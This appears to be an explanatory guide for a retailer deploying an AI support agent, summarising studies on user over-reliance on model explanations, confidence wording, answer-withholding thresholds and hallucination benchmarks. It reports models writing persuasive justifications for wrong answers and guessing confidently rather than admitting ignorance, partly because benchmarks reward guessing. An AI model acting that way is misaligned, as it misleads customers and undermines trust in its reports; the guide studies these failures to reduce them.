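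The differences in overall accuracy could be chance (*p* = 0.08). Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because most of the answers were right, so participants could score well by accepting nearly everything. Suppose the retailer's staff check 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and behave like these participants. They would make about 77 mistakes with model-written explanations, compared with 109 with the full article and 162 with paragraphs. But about 60 of the 77 would be wrong answers that they accepted, compared with 19 with paragraphs. These mistakes are worse for the retailer because they reach the customer, whereas a right answer that staff reject only needs a second look.

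The three groups did about equally well on simple facts, but on lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than those given a model's explanation. People given three paragraphs tended to reject these longer answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed.

Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. However, they rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. An explanation can therefore make the whole system seem more reliable.

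The instruction to justify the answer probably made the explanations more misleading than an attempt to find errors would have. Some explanations argued against a wrong answer even though they were meant to justify it, and the researchers kept these in the test. They suggest trying explanations that present the case for and against an answer. They excluded results from people who had barely opened the supporting information. A retailer's customers often won't open it at all, so they may catch fewer errors.

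### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment with the fictional assistant Theta. As well as adding links to some answers, they added a one-paragraph explanation to some. The table shows how often participants submitted the correct answer:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
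| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, links alone helped most, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of that benefit.

Without links, participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, rating the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With neither links nor an explanation, they wanted to ask a follow-up question for about 65% of wrong answers. Adding an explanation reduced this to about 28%. A customer satisfied with an explanation has less reason to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

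The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

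People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also cautions that readers may miss a contradiction in a long or technical explanation.

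An explanation helps when it contains something the reader can check. Suppose a retailer's agent refuses a return and tells the customer, "You ordered the kettle on 3 March, which is more than 90 days ago." She can compare the date with her receipt and count the days. If the agent instead says, "Sale goods leave our stock system, so we can't process them as returns", the reason sounds plausible but gives her nothing to check. The retailer could have software insert the order date and the exact sentence from the returns page, so the model can't invent either.

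### Length and stated confidence

Longer explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its text alone. Older models such as GPT-3.5 had written the answers, which were to multiple-choice exam questions and trivia.

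In one set of experiments, people judged answers that came with a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, they rated the right one more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

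The models' word probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than their explanations were. A model calculates probabilities for the possible next words as it generates an answer, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Estimates based on them scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, while people who read ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%.

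Steyvers and colleagues therefore tested a rule that matches the wording to the model's probability, *p*, using two thresholds, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂:

- "I am not sure" if *p* ≤ *θ*₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if *θ*₁ < *p* ≤ *θ*₂
- "I am sure" if *p* > *θ*₂

A simulation of the rule kept only the estimates people had made when the wording happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

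But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Expressing doubt is therefore more useful if users also get a way to resolve it, such as the relevant passage or a member of staff to ask.

A confidence level the model writes in its reply is less reliable than one based on its probabilities. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that most models were overconfident on a trivia test, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between the confidence ChatGPT-5 reported and its accuracy. If the retailer's agent tells customers it is "80% sure", the retailer should check whether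 about 80% of those answers are right.

### Choosing when to warn or withhold an answer

A company can also base warnings on how well the retrieved passages support an answer. The software might work as follows:

1. The model drafts an answer from the passages.
2. A judge, usually another model, scores the support for each claim from 0 to 1.
3. The software takes the lowest score, so that well-supported claims can't hide an unsupported one.
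4. It shows the answer if the score is high, adds a warning if the score is in between, and withholds the answer if the score is low.

The judge will make mistakes, as automatic judges of citations do, so the retailer needs to find out what the scores mean in practice. Suppose staff grade 1,000 draft answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. These numbers are made up for illustration:

| Support score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
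|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 700 | 20 | 97% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 140 | 25 | 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

If the software withholds every answer below a chosen threshold, the results are:

| Threshold | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 200 |

Each successive increase in the threshold withholds more right answers for every wrong answer it stops. Setting it at 0.5 stops 30 wrong answers and withholds 20 right ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 stops another 25 wrong answers but withholds 140 more right ones, or 5.6 for each wrong answer stopped.

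The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to score models. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which means a threshold of 0.7 in the example. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the cut-off rises to 90%, and the retailer should use a threshold of 0.9.

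The retailer can set different thresholds for different topics. A wrong answer about gift wrapping is a nuisance, but one about the returns deadline could cost a customer her refund. The retailer may also need to change the value of 0 for a refusal. If staff can answer quickly, a refusal does the customer little harm, but on a Sunday night she may have to wait until morning.

Even the highest threshold leaves 20 wrong answers, some of which might have full support from an outdated page.

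A warning is a compromise between showing and withholding an answer. If the retailer withholds answers that score below 0.7 and adds a warning to those between 0.7 and 0.9, 165 answers will have a warning. Of these, 25 (15%) are wrong, compared with 20 (3%) of the 720 answers without one. Customers can therefore see which answers most need checking, which they couldn't do if every answer had the same notice that AI can make mistakes.

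Software can also look for signs of uncertainty without using the sources. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and the software withheld the answer if they didn't. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but also the number of right ones. The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

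Kalai and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks discourage such checks. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing can only help a model's score. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy on these questions than GPT-5-mini, although it made far more errors because it answered almost everything. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. The retailer could put a similar instruction in its agent's prompt, but the model would still have to estimate its own chance of being right, and a threshold in software is easier to test and enforce.

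### How often current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about subjects such as business, law and health. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

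The rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. It excludes questions that the model answered correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

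A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures give the approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
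| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. Gemini 4 Argon gives the fewest wrong answers but fully answers only about half of the questions. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and has a hallucination rate of only 8%, so a low rate doesn't require a powerful model.

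Rates from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but 4% a month later, after the company removed questions that had become too easy. Other tests can give very different results. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. A company comparing models should therefore use rates from one version of one test.

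AA-Omniscience tests what a model has learned in training, so it also doesn't directly predict how often an agent will be wrong when it has documents to consult. An agent that answers from help pages can fail in other ways, such as missing the right passage, misreading it or relying on an outdated one.

Guessing matters most when the search doesn't find the answer, especially if the retailer has left the general-knowledge setting on. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model misreads 2% of those passages. For the other 5%, suppose the model guesses at the rate *g* that it does on AA-Omniscience, and every guess is wrong. The share of questions it answers wrongly is then:

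0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × *g*

This gives an error rate of 2.1% for a model with a 4% hallucination rate and 4.9% for one with a 59% rate. The second model guesses about 15 times as often as the first but makes only about 2.3 times as many errors. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because a model may guess more or less often when its prompt contains a few irrelevant passages.

A tendency to admit ignorance may also help an agent search more effectively. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models with less knowledge but low hallucination rates could work well with tools, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer.

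Tests that supply documents are a better guide for the retailer. Artificial Analysis runs one such test, Harvey LAB-AA, which has agents do legal work and checks the results against the source documents. Work that contains a significant made-up claim gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.
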